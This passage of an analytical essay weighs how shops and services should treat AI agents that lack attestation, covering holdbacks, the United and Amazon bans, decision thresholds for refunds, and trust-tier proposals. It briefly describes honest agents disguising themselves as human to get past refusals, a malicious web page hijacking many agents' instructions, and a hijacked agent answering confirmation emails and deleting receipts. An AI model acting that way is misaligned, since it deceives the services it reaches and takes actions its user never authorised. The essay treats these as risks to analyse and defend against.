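Websites could still use attestations for statistics. Suppose an advertisement receives 1,000 clicks, 450 of them with an attestation. With a 10% holdback, about 500 clicks probably came from devices that could attest and the rest from devices that could not. If nearly all visitors from other advertisements can attest, the advertiser has good reason to investigate this one, even though it cannot tell which clicks were fraudulent.

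With a holdback, the website can't act on individual cases. An attacker whose device would receive a bad verdict can withhold the token, and the website has to treat him like an honest visitor whose browser is in the holdback. Wiser and colleagues also found some critical uses that needed a definite answer every time. Websites currently rely on fingerprinting for these, and a holdback would give them a reason to continue.

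Choosing the right percentage is also hard. With a 1% holdback, a website operator might accept losing 1% of honest visitors, especially if the site's existing checks already drive away more. A 50% holdback would prevent that, but attestation would then save honest visitors much less trouble, and the statistics would be less precise.

Even a well-chosen holdback would not ensure equal treatment. A website could give every visitor without a token a CAPTCHA instead of refusing them. With a 5% holdback, someone using a popular browser would face a CAPTCHA on one website in 20, while someone using an unsupported browser would face one on every website. This is much better than exclusion, but it still puts pressure on people to switch browsers.

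At the W3C meeting in September 2023, Pfeiffenberger said that Google had stopped exploring the proposal for the web. Feedback had shown that the holdback did not go far enough, and neither browsers nor users had an incentive to maintain it. A browser could drop the holdback to give its users easier access, and users could override it for the same reason. A holdback would probably need an enforceable rule for all browsers and attesters.

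### Bans that depend on permission

Companies can also exclude agents without considering attestations. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines banned unauthorised third-party AI agents from booking flights. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that the ban covers United's website and app as well as travel agencies and price-comparison services. People may still use AI to search for flights, but a human has to make the booking, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents* (2026).

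United gives two main reasons. Customers who share their login details with an agent might expose sensitive information, and the agent might buy the wrong ticket, change an account or spend frequent-flyer miles. An agent might also break federal rules at check-in, where passengers must personally confirm that their bags contain no prohibited items such as explosives.

The second reason is a strong one for barring agents from check-in, but it does not explain a ban on bookings, since an agent could buy the ticket and leave the declaration to the passenger. The first reason does apply to bookings, though an airline could reduce that risk by giving agents limited access that does not require the customer's password.

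United also has a commercial motive, which its chief executive, Scott Kirby, has acknowledged. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* quotes him as saying he does not want to "create another middleman". The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that flight searches cost airlines money, so United probably also wants to avoid paying for a surge in bot searches. Islands reports that JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines were partly concerned that AI intermediaries might eventually demand payment.

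Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, in September, less than two weeks after its launch. It had first asked Meta to exclude the store voluntarily. Customers who used Muse on Amazon saw a warning that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the store's conditions of use. Amazon complained that Meta had not asked for permission, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reports that an Amazon spokesperson said such applications should operate openly and respect a company's decision not to participate.

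Meta disputes the claim about security. It says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, runs in a secure virtual machine, asks the user before it takes sensitive actions, and has a separate agent that must approve whatever it sends online. A shop that receives a request from Muse cannot verify any of this from the request alone. Attestation could help with part of this disagreement, for instance by showing which software build handles the passwords.

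It would not settle the disagreement about permission. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* reports that Amazon does not allow any external agents to browse or buy from its store. Amazon also has its own AI shopping tools, so it benefits when customers cannot use a competitor's. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship. Amazon can point out that its tool for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out, which is roughly what it asks of Meta.

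Both bans depend on permission. An agent with a valid signature and a perfect hardware report would still need authorisation from United or Amazon, and an approved agent could get in without a signature or report. The refusal counts at the start therefore do not apply to these bans, since higher coverage would not reduce the number of honest agents they exclude.

Other companies in the same industries have chosen partnerships. Southwest built a plugin that lets people book its flights with ChatGPT. Walmart has partnered with Meta on Muse, and the travel sites Expedia and Booking are working with OpenAI, according to The Paypers' *United Airlines restricts AI agents over security risks*. These partnerships suggest that companies can manage the security risks well enough to offer some access. They do not show that it is safe to admit every unknown agent, because a partner has a contract and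 a reputation to lose.

A ban loses a company few sales at present. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026, and AI agents placed 500 of the food orders and booked four of the rides, or about one transaction in 635,000, as Engadget reports. This count may leave out agents that Uber did not recognise. United has said that it will keep evaluating how third-party AI agents interact with its services, according to Yeni Şafak's *United Airlines restricts third-party AI agents over data risks*. If agents become common, a ban will lose companies more sales. A company concerned mainly with security could then publish technical conditions that any agent can meet, whereas one that wants to keep out intermediaries would have reason to continue approving partners individually.

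### When honest agents pass as human

A website that refuses declared agents gives honest developers a reason to disguise theirs, as in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Muse is in the same position. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself, but Amazon's policy would deny it access if it did.

When refusals lead honest agents to pose as human, disguise becomes weaker evidence of harm. Suppose all thieves' agents pose as human but only 5% of honest agents do. A thief's agent is then 20 times as likely as an honest one to be disguised. If refusals lead 80% of honest agents to pose as human, this likelihood ratio falls to 1.25, and even a shop that could detect disguise perfectly would learn almost nothing about which disguised agents are harmful.

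The shop also loses honest operators' track records if a returns company submits its claims through hundreds of ordinary-looking browsers instead of under one signature. The shop then has more trouble isolating one fraudulent customer of that company, which gives it another reason to adopt broad rules.

Human customers suffer too, because a shop that knows many agents look like human visitors will test every apparently human visitor more often. CAPTCHAs are a poor test, since bots now solve them faster and more reliably than people do, according to Mozilla. Websites have responded by asking for email addresses or logins, or by telling visitors to turn off their VPNs, so even people who don't use agents lose some privacy.

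### Who controls the attestations

When a website requires an attestation, whoever issues it can decide which agents get in. An issuer might refuse a competitor's product, charge a high fee or set conditions that suit its own software. It could also make a mistake that thousands of websites then repeat.

The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the architecture of internet standards, warns that client attestation can significantly reduce the openness of the internet, and cites Web Environment Integrity as an example. Anyone who follows the published standards can currently build an email program or a browser that works with everyone else's. Under an attestation requirement, an issuer would also have to approve the program or the device.

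With Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, a device receives a limited number of tokens that it can present to websites without linking its visits together. This protects privacy, but the tokens depend on device attestation, so a person still needs hardware and software that the manufacturer controls. Mozilla argues that if websites relied on such tokens more widely, access to the web would depend on buying expensive hardware from a few companies.

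Participants in the W3C meeting disagreed about whether competition would solve the problem. One suggested that new issuers would appear to serve people the large ones had turned away. Pfeiffenberger thought a new issuer would struggle to prove itself as reliable as an established one, so websites would be slow to accept it. His concern seems more realistic for small issuers, because a website gains little from accepting an issuer that covers 0.1% of its visitors but still has to do all the work of checking whether that issuer is honest.

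A single intermediary can change the way many unrelated websites treat Tor users. Khattak and colleagues found that Cloudflare's systems accounted for about 70% of the block pages in the paired downloads. During the study, the rate of blocking on Cloudflare's sites suddenly dropped, possibly because of a change in policy, while other blocking continued as before. This change helped Tor users, but a stricter policy could spread just as quickly.

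Mozilla and its partners have sketched an alternative called Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, in which many organisations could vouch for a visitor. A site that knows a person has something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number, gives that person's browser several tokens. The browser can trade one of them to another website for a credential with a hidden counter. That website can raise the counter after good behaviour or lower it after abuse, but learns only whether the visitor is still within the limit. An AI agent could carry its user's credential, or its operator could vouch for it.

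The website would know that one of its trusted issuers had vouched for the visitor, but not which one. This protects privacy, since an issuer's name reveals where somebody has an account. But the website would then have to give all new visitors the same initial access, in practice the level that suits its least reliable issuer. It would also struggle to notice if one issuer was vouching for bots. Mozilla proposes calculating a combined score for each issuer from encrypted reports. It acknowledges that without good information, websites may accept only a few issuers they consider safe, which could create new gatekeepers.

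PACT would not lock out people without a token, because they could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account. PACT limits the volume of abuse but does not show that an agent is honest, so a thief with one valid subscription could still make one false refund claim. The design still needs a rigorous privacy and security analysis.

### Whether strictness raises coverage

Defenders of strict rules can reply that strictness raises coverage, which is held fixed in the refusal counts. An honest developer gains little from signing requests while websites accept unsigned ones, and websites do not want to require signatures while few agents sign. A firm deadline could break this deadlock. If the marketplace gave a year's notice and coverage rose from 5% to 95% in that time, the marketplace would refuse 49,500 honest agents when the rule took effect, instead of 940,500. Each exemption for a careless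 developer also removes a reason to fix the problem.

Gmail's experience supports this reply, since unauthenticated mail fell sharply after Google began requiring authentication. But a small shop does not have Gmail's power over senders. Authentication was also common before Google required it, so only a minority of honest senders still had to adopt it.

A deadline only helps if honest agents can comply. Suppose 10% of them cannot, because they run on unsupported hardware or because their users would have to give up their privacy. A Tor user, for example, would lose the main benefit of Tor by revealing a stable identity. Even if all the other honest agents attest, the marketplace will still refuse these 99,000, however long it waits.

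Strictness also does not encourage attestation if a website refuses even declared agents, as Amazon's ban does, because developers have a reason to sign their requests only if signed agents get access that unsigned ones do not. Google, by contrast, told email senders how to comply with its 2024 rule and accepted mail from those that did. The rule applied only to large senders. A marketplace could similarly start by requiring signing from operators that send thousands of claims a day, which are the most likely to have staff who can add it, before it asks anything of a person who runs one agent at home.

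## Choosing what an unattested agent may do

What the shop should let an agent do depends not only on the probability that the agent is harmful, but also on what the shop gains by serving an honest agent and loses by serving a harmful one. The shop might let an agent with a 10% chance of being harmful read the returns policy, but not let the same agent change the bank account that receives a refund.

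### The decision threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the agent is harmful, *B* the value to the shop of serving an honest agent, and *L* the loss from serving a harmful one. If the shop refuses, it gains and loses nothing. If it allows the action, it can expect

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

This is positive when *p* × (*B* + *L*) is less than *B*, so the shop should refuse when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

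| Action | *B* | *L* | Threshold | Silent agent at 1.05% | Silent agent at 16.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a price page | $0.10 | $0.10 | 50% | Allow | Allow |
| Receive a $100 refund | $5 | $100 | 4.8% | Allow | Refuse |

If no harmful agent attests, the probability that a silent agent is harmful is 1.05% at 5% coverage and 16.8% at 95% coverage, as calculated earlier. On each refund it pays, the shop gains an average of $3.90 at the lower probability and loses an average of $12.65 at the higher one. The agent can still read prices in both cases, so the shop doesn't need to sort agents into trusted and untrusted ones before it knows what they want.

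The shop's own *B* can leave out most of the loss a refusal causes. A customer with a valid $100 claim and no other way to submit it loses $100. If the shop counted that loss too, *B* would be $105 and the threshold would be 51%. If the customer can fill in a form instead, they lose only a few minutes and the threshold stays near 4.8%. A strict rule for agents is therefore much easier to justify when the shop offers another route, provided that customers who rely on assistive technology can use it.

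### Losses that are hard to price or reverse

The formula needs a single figure for *L*. Suppose an agent asks to change the email address on a customer's account. A thief who succeeds could place orders, read old delivery addresses and lock the customer out. If the shop's guesses for *L* range from $50 to $5,000 and *B* is $5, the threshold is between 9.1% and 0.1%. A silent agent at 1.05% falls inside that range, so the shop can't use the formula to decide until it narrows its guess.

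Low thresholds are also hard to test. If the shop checks 1,000 requests by hand and finds no harmful agent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% interval. If *B* is $5 and *L* is above roughly $1,660, the shop cannot conclude from this sample that an action is safe enough.

The formula also ignores what the shop could learn by waiting. After a few wrong refunds, the shop can change its rule and perhaps recover some of the money. If it deletes a customer's records at an agent's request, changing the rule later won't restore them. Losses can also occur together, since one malicious web page could change the instructions of thousands of agents in an afternoon. The average loss per agent might look acceptable even though one bad day would bankrupt the shop.

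For such actions, the shop should either require proof of authority from everyone, human or agent, or make the actions reversible. For example, it could hold a change of email address for 48 hours and notify the old address.

### Responses between allowing and refusing

Voit and colleagues write that a relying party can allow a connection, deny it, direct it to a particular part of the system, or apply policies to it, such as a rate limit. A shop that handles refunds has six main options.

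| Response | Effect on the risk | Cost to honest agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Removes it | They lose the service | Thieves may switch to a disguise |
| Allow | None | None | Harmful agents get the full amount |
| Allow with limits | Lowers *L* | Large claims need another route | Many small claims add up |
| Ask for evidence | Separates agents that can supply it from the rest | Delay, or refusal if they cannot | Some thieves can supply it too |
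| Confirm with the person | Stops agents acting without the account holder | A few minutes, and some missed messages | The account holder may be the thief |
| Delay | Gives other evidence time to arrive | They wait for their money | Sometimes no other evidence exists |

A business can often limit what an unattested agent may do instead of refusing it. At 16.8%, the shop breaks even when *L* is $24.75, so it could pay silent agents up to $24 without further checks, as long as serving an honest one is still worth $5.

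Confirmation from the customer can restore the full amount. Suppose the shop emails the address on the order, 90% of thieves cannot answer, and 5% of honest customers miss the message. Among agents whose customers confirm, the probability of harm falls from 16.8% to 2.1%, which is below the threshold for a $100 refund.

A delay is useful only if the shop will learn something in the meantime. The shop can wait for the inspection of a returned item or the carrier's investigation of a missing parcel. If it expects neither, waiting mostly inconveniences honest customers.

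### When to ask for a signature

Under Web Bot Auth, a website can respond to an unsigned request with status code 403 ("forbidden") and an Accept-Signature header that describes the signature it wants. The agent can then sign the request and send it again. Meunier and Major also allow the site to ask for a nonce, a value intended for a single use, which makes a captured signature harder to reuse. If a signature is used more often than the site permits, the site can reply with status code 429 ("too many requests") and ask for a new one.

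Whether asking is worthwhile depends on who can answer. Let *x* be the share of silent honest agents that sign when asked, and *y* the share of silent harmful ones. If the shop would otherwise refuse, and it pays only the agents that sign, its expected gain per request is

(1 − *p*) × *x* × *B* − *p* × *y* × *L*

With *p* at 16.8%, *x* at 50% and *y* at 5%, the expected gain from asking for a signature on a $100 refund is $1.24. The shop should ask for one if asking costs less than that, including the cost of losing customers who give up. If more than about 12% of harmful agents can sign, the shop would lose money by paying the signers, so asking achieves nothing.

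If the shop accepts any signature, *y* could be close to 100%, because a thief can sign under a new domain of his own. The shop would do better to require a signature from a domain with a good record, though this also lowers *x*, because honest newcomers have no record yet.

At 1.05%, the shop would pay without asking. Suppose it asks anyway, and 10% of the silent honest agents sign but no thieves do. Each agent that still hasn't signed then has a 1.2% probability of being harmful. The shop would pay those agents too, so asking has only caused a delay. It might still ask a small random sample to estimate *x* and *y*.

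Asking is most useful when an unsigned claim names a company that normally signs, because *x* is then close to 100% and *y* is close to zero.

The drawback is that the shop refuses any client that does not support the protocol, so a person using an ordinary browser would see an error page. The shop should therefore require the protocol only for requests that matter, such as refunds, and use the error page to offer another route, such as confirmation by email.

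### Trust tiers in AGTP-TRUST

A service could also sort agents into grades in advance instead of working out a threshold for each request. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes three tiers for agents that use AGTP, a proposed protocol for AI agents. The latest version, dated 30 October 2026, is an individual's draft, not an IETF standard, and parts of it are placeholders.

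- Tier 1 agents have passed a check at registration. The operator proves control of a domain, enters the agent in a public log, or proves control of both a domain and a blockchain address.
- Tier 2 agents state which organisation they belong to, without cryptographic proof.
- Tier 3 agents are for development and testing only.

If an agent's identity document does not give a tier and the server has no registration record for the agent, the server must put it in Tier 2 with the warning "verification-incomplete". The server must not promote it to Tier 1 or demote it to Tier 3. An agent with an unsupported verification type also goes into Tier 2.

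Under the draft's default, a Tier 2 agent without an additional certificate may only query documents and knowledge bases, so the refund agent could read the returns policy but not claim a refund. This roughly fits the threshold calculation, since reading usually does little harm. But the default doesn't take the amount or coverage into account, so it treats a $2 claim from an agent at 1.05% the same as a $2,000 claim from one at 16.8%.

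The tiers mainly disadvantage developers who have not completed registration. A developer can use the public log without owning a domain, but every route to Tier 1 requires a package in AGTP's "governed" format and a chain of certificates. An honest open-source agent run at home would probably stay in Tier 2. Hood also leaves the procedure for moving between tiers to a later version, so an agent that gets its documents late has no defined way to move up.

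The server must give precedence to the tier an operator declares over the registration record, and other parties may base their policies on the response header that repeats the declaration. A relying party that did not check the declaration would therefore treat an operator that falsely claimed Tier 1 better than one that honestly declared no tier.

Separately from its tier, an agent can carry a trust score between 0 and 1. New agents should receive between 0.40 and 0.60, and 0 is reserved for agents with evidence against them, so the scale distinguishes unknown agents from distrusted ones. A score of 0.5 does not mean that a newcomer has a 50% chance of being honest. A shop that read it that way would refuse almost every newcomer's refund request. Hood lets whoever uses the scores decide what intermediate values mean and whether to set thresholds.

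The rule for scores that lack a calculation time has improved. In the May version, Hood required recipients to reject such a score. Recipients now treat it as absent and keep the rest of the identity document. But the recommended time limits could still leave honest agents without a usable score. For a purchase, a score should be at most 30 seconds old, while the companies that issue scores may wait up to five minutes between updates. An agent whose score is updated every five minutes would meet the limit only 10% of the time.

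### The trust index of the Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS), described in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), is closer to a directory with ratings. It ties each agent to a domain name. To register an agent, the operator needs a domain, a version number, at least one address where others can reach the agent, and a request for an identity certificate. Courtney works at GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names.

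This minimum gives the agent a baseline in a "Trust Index". The operator can raise the agent's scores with optional documents, such as a certificate that names the organisation, a signed description of the agent, audit reports and a legal-entity identifier (a standard code for an organisation).

GoDaddy's *Agents*, a developer reference, describes a search that ranks registered agents. Users can change the weights of the identity and integrity scores or set a minimum for either. By default, the search excludes only agents with revoked registrations. The reference does not give the ranking formula, but if optional documents raise the scores and the scores determine the order, an agent without those documents will tend to rank below a similar agent that has them.

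A ranking that favours agents with documents penalises those without them, and it can exaggerate a small difference. Suppose a customer searches for a refund agent and finds 50, of which ten have audit reports. If few honest agents have such reports, lacking one is almost no evidence that an agent is harmful. Yet the ten could fill the first page of results, and the other 40 might never get a customer. The shop's threshold would instead let all 50 through.

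Individuals and small developers would suffer most from this, because they are less likely to have paid for an audit or to have a legal-entity identifier. The same search can also exclude them if a customer sets a high minimum, and it does not show unregistered agents. As a safeguard, GoDaddy's service can return an explanation of an agent's trust assessment, which might show an operator what is missing.

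An index can also use evidence of behaviour. GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* describes monitoring services that would lower an agent's score when its transactions suddenly start to fail. Other agents could then refuse to connect to it before anyone revoked its certificate. This would catch some agents that turn harmful despite being well documented, which a count of documents would miss.

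Courtney and colleagues also match the strength of a check to the risk of the transaction. At the Bronze level, a client checks an agent's certificate. Silver adds a signed DNS record, and Gold adds a public log of registrations. If the log is unreachable, the client falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. That is sensible for a price enquiry, but for a $50,000 payment, the draft's own example, the client should wait until the log is reachable again, because an attacker may have blocked access to it.

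### Loosemore's limits on the action

AGTP-TRUST and ANS both depend on agents that register or carry documents. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), an August briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, also covers agents that do neither. Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that somebody controls the account, not as proof that a human is acting, because an agent in a customer's own browser or app can look just like the customer.

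He proposes that a service check and record any evidence an agent brings of who runs it and what its user allowed. For consequential actions, the service should also set a spending cap, ask the person for a fresh confirmation, issue a receipt and provide a way to undo the result, whether or not the agent brings such evidence.

The briefing's diagram nevertheless includes the rule "No signature, no entry". The rule could work for a separate channel that admits only declared agents. Applying it to every visitor would lock out human customers, and applying it only to visitors that look like agents would encourage agents to disguise themselves.

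The limits raise the decision threshold by reducing *L*. Suppose the shop caps automatic refunds at $50 and pays them as store credit, so that it can cancel 60% of the credit it issues by mistake. *L* is then $20 instead of $100, and with a *B* of $5 the threshold rises from 4.8% to 20%. The silent agent, at 16.8%, is now below the threshold, so the shop could serve it without learning anything more about it.

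Confirmations and receipts help only if they reach the customer through a channel the agent does not control. Many agents can read their user's email, and a hijacked one could answer the confirmation request and delete the receipt. A prompt on the customer's phone is safer if the agent cannot operate the phone.

Loosemore draws some support from payments, where early schemes combine a signed instruction, a tightly restricted means of payment and a record. But he does not know whether the same approach will work for benefits, health, housing or complaints, and a payment is much easier to undo than an eviction.

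### Harm from many small actions

The limits work best against a single large action that the customer did not want. They would not stop a thief who controls 500 accounts and takes $10,000 by having agents submit a false $20 claim from each. Every claim is below the cap, the thief answers the confirmations and gets the receipts himself, and no customer asks the shop to undo anything. The controls fail here because they protect customers from agents that exceed their instructions, and the thief's agents are following his.

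The shop can respond by limiting the total claimed per bank account, delivery address or anything else that is hard to obtain in large numbers. It can also keep checking one claim in 20 at random. On average, it would check one of the thief's claims for every $400 he took, and if many claims shared a bank account, one discovery could expose the rest. A daily limit on all unattested claims would cap the total loss, and the shop could inspect any further claims instead of refusing them.

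Even reading price pages can become harmful in bulk. One extra visit does almost no harm, but a competitor that requests every page each minute could slow the site for everyone. The loss per visit then depends on the number of visits, which a threshold for a single visit does not account for.

Large numbers of honest requests can also cause harm. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform to file them. Suppose the municipality used to receive 1,000 objections a year and each cost €100 to process. Its annual costs would rise from €100,000 to €500,000. Asking people to confirm their objections would hardly reduce the number, because they did want to object. A cap could deny them a legal right.

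Loosemore accepts that his approach will not deal with all of this demand. He notes that the published cases involve people, professional representatives and campaigns that use AI, not autonomous agents. In Computer Weekly, he warned government of an "imminent explosion in demand" and expected the same for the private sector. A service facing this demand needs better ways to measure and process AI-assisted submissions, and checking agents' signatures would do little to help.

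### Four policies compared

A shop can combine limits on actions with any of four policies for handling a missing attestation. The table's figures are for $100 refunds and the earlier population of 10,000 agents, including 100 harmful ones, none of which attest.

| Policy | Attacks stopped | Honest agents harmed | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all silence | All 100, until thieves learn to attest | 9,405 at 5% coverage, 495 at 95% | Whether an attestation arrived |
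| Ignore silence | None | None | None |
| Penalise by coverage | None at 5% coverage, all 100 at 95% | None at 5% coverage, 495 at 95% | Coverage, the share of harmful agents, how often they attest, *B* and *L* |
| Penalise only lost evidence | Those that use a name or account with a record of attestation | Those whose attestation lapses by accident | Each operator's or account's past evidence |

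If 5% of honest agents can attest, a shop that refuses all unattested agents earns $2,475 from the 495 honest agents it still serves. If it serves unattested agents too, it earns $39,500, because it serves all 9,900 honest agents and loses $10,000 to thieves. If 95% can attest, refusing unattested agents earns $47,025, while serving them still earns $39,500. The two policies earn the same when about 80% of honest agents can attest.

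Penalising by coverage means either ignoring silence or refusing, whichever is better at the given coverage. It needs the most information, but mistakes near the switching point cost little. A shop that still ignores silence at 85% coverage loses about $0.26 per agent compared with refusing. Refusing at 5% coverage would be a mistake costing about $3.70 per agent.

Penalising agents only when their usual evidence is missing applies the no-downgrade rule for software packages. Suppose 30 of the 100 thieves use a name or account that normally comes with a signature, and 20 honest agents lose their signatures by accident. The policy then earns $42,400. At 5% coverage, this would be the best result of the four, but 30 is probably too many because few names would have a record of signing. At 95%, the policy earns less than refusing every agent without evidence, because 70 thieves still get paid.

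The last two policies work well together. The shop can question lost evidence from the start, since this harms few honest agents, and penalise other silence only once coverage is high enough. Neither policy deters whitewashing as newcomers' dues do, so the shop may still need lower limits for new agents, signed or not.

### Tightening the rule as coverage grows

The coverage at which silence alone justifies a refusal depends on the size of the refund. If 1% of agents are harmful and none of those attest, it is

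1 − (*L* / *B*) / 99

The 99 is the number of honest agents for each harmful one. With *B* at $5, this gives the following schedule:

| Refund | Coverage above which the shop should refuse silent agents |
|---|---|
| $20 | 96% |
| $50 | 90% |
| $100 | 80% |
| $250 | 49% |
| $500 | Any |

The shop should therefore tighten its rule for large refunds first. For $500, even an average agent is slightly too risky, so an unattested one always needs another check. These figures are somewhat strict. If half of the harmful agents attested, the figure for $100 would rise to 90%, and customers who make large purchases are probably worth more than $5 to the shop. The shop should also apply the schedule to each class of agent separately, because coverage differs between classes.

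Operators need notice because adding signatures takes time. The shop could announce that unsigned claims for $100 or more will need email confirmation starting six months after coverage has stayed above 80% for two quarters. During those six months, it could tell operators which of their claims the rule would affect, much as DMARC lets domain owners collect reports before they ask for stricter handling of mail. It should suspend the rule if coverage drops, for example because a verifier is down.

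When the shop refuses an agent, it should give a reason. Voit and colleagues recommend this for attestation, and Loosemore for services in general. A useful reason includes the missing item and the alternative, such as "no signature received, please confirm by email". It should not reveal the agent's fraud score or the exact limits, because thieves could use that information to stay just below the limits.

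People also need a way to appeal. Hood compares trust scores to credit ratings and points to credit bureaus' experience with disputes and corrections. At 95% coverage, the shop would refuse 495 honest agents and 100 thieves. Suppose all 595 appeal, each review costs $2, and the reviewers accept every honest agent and reject 90% of the thieves. The shop gains $2,475 from the honest agents, loses $1,000 to the 10 thieves it accepts and spends $1,190 on reviews, which leaves $285.

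If each review cost $3, the shop would lose $310 by offering appeals, even though they would return $49,500 to customers with valid claims. A shop that considers only its own profit might therefore not offer them. For a large marketplace that customers can't easily avoid, there is a good case for making appeals a legal duty.
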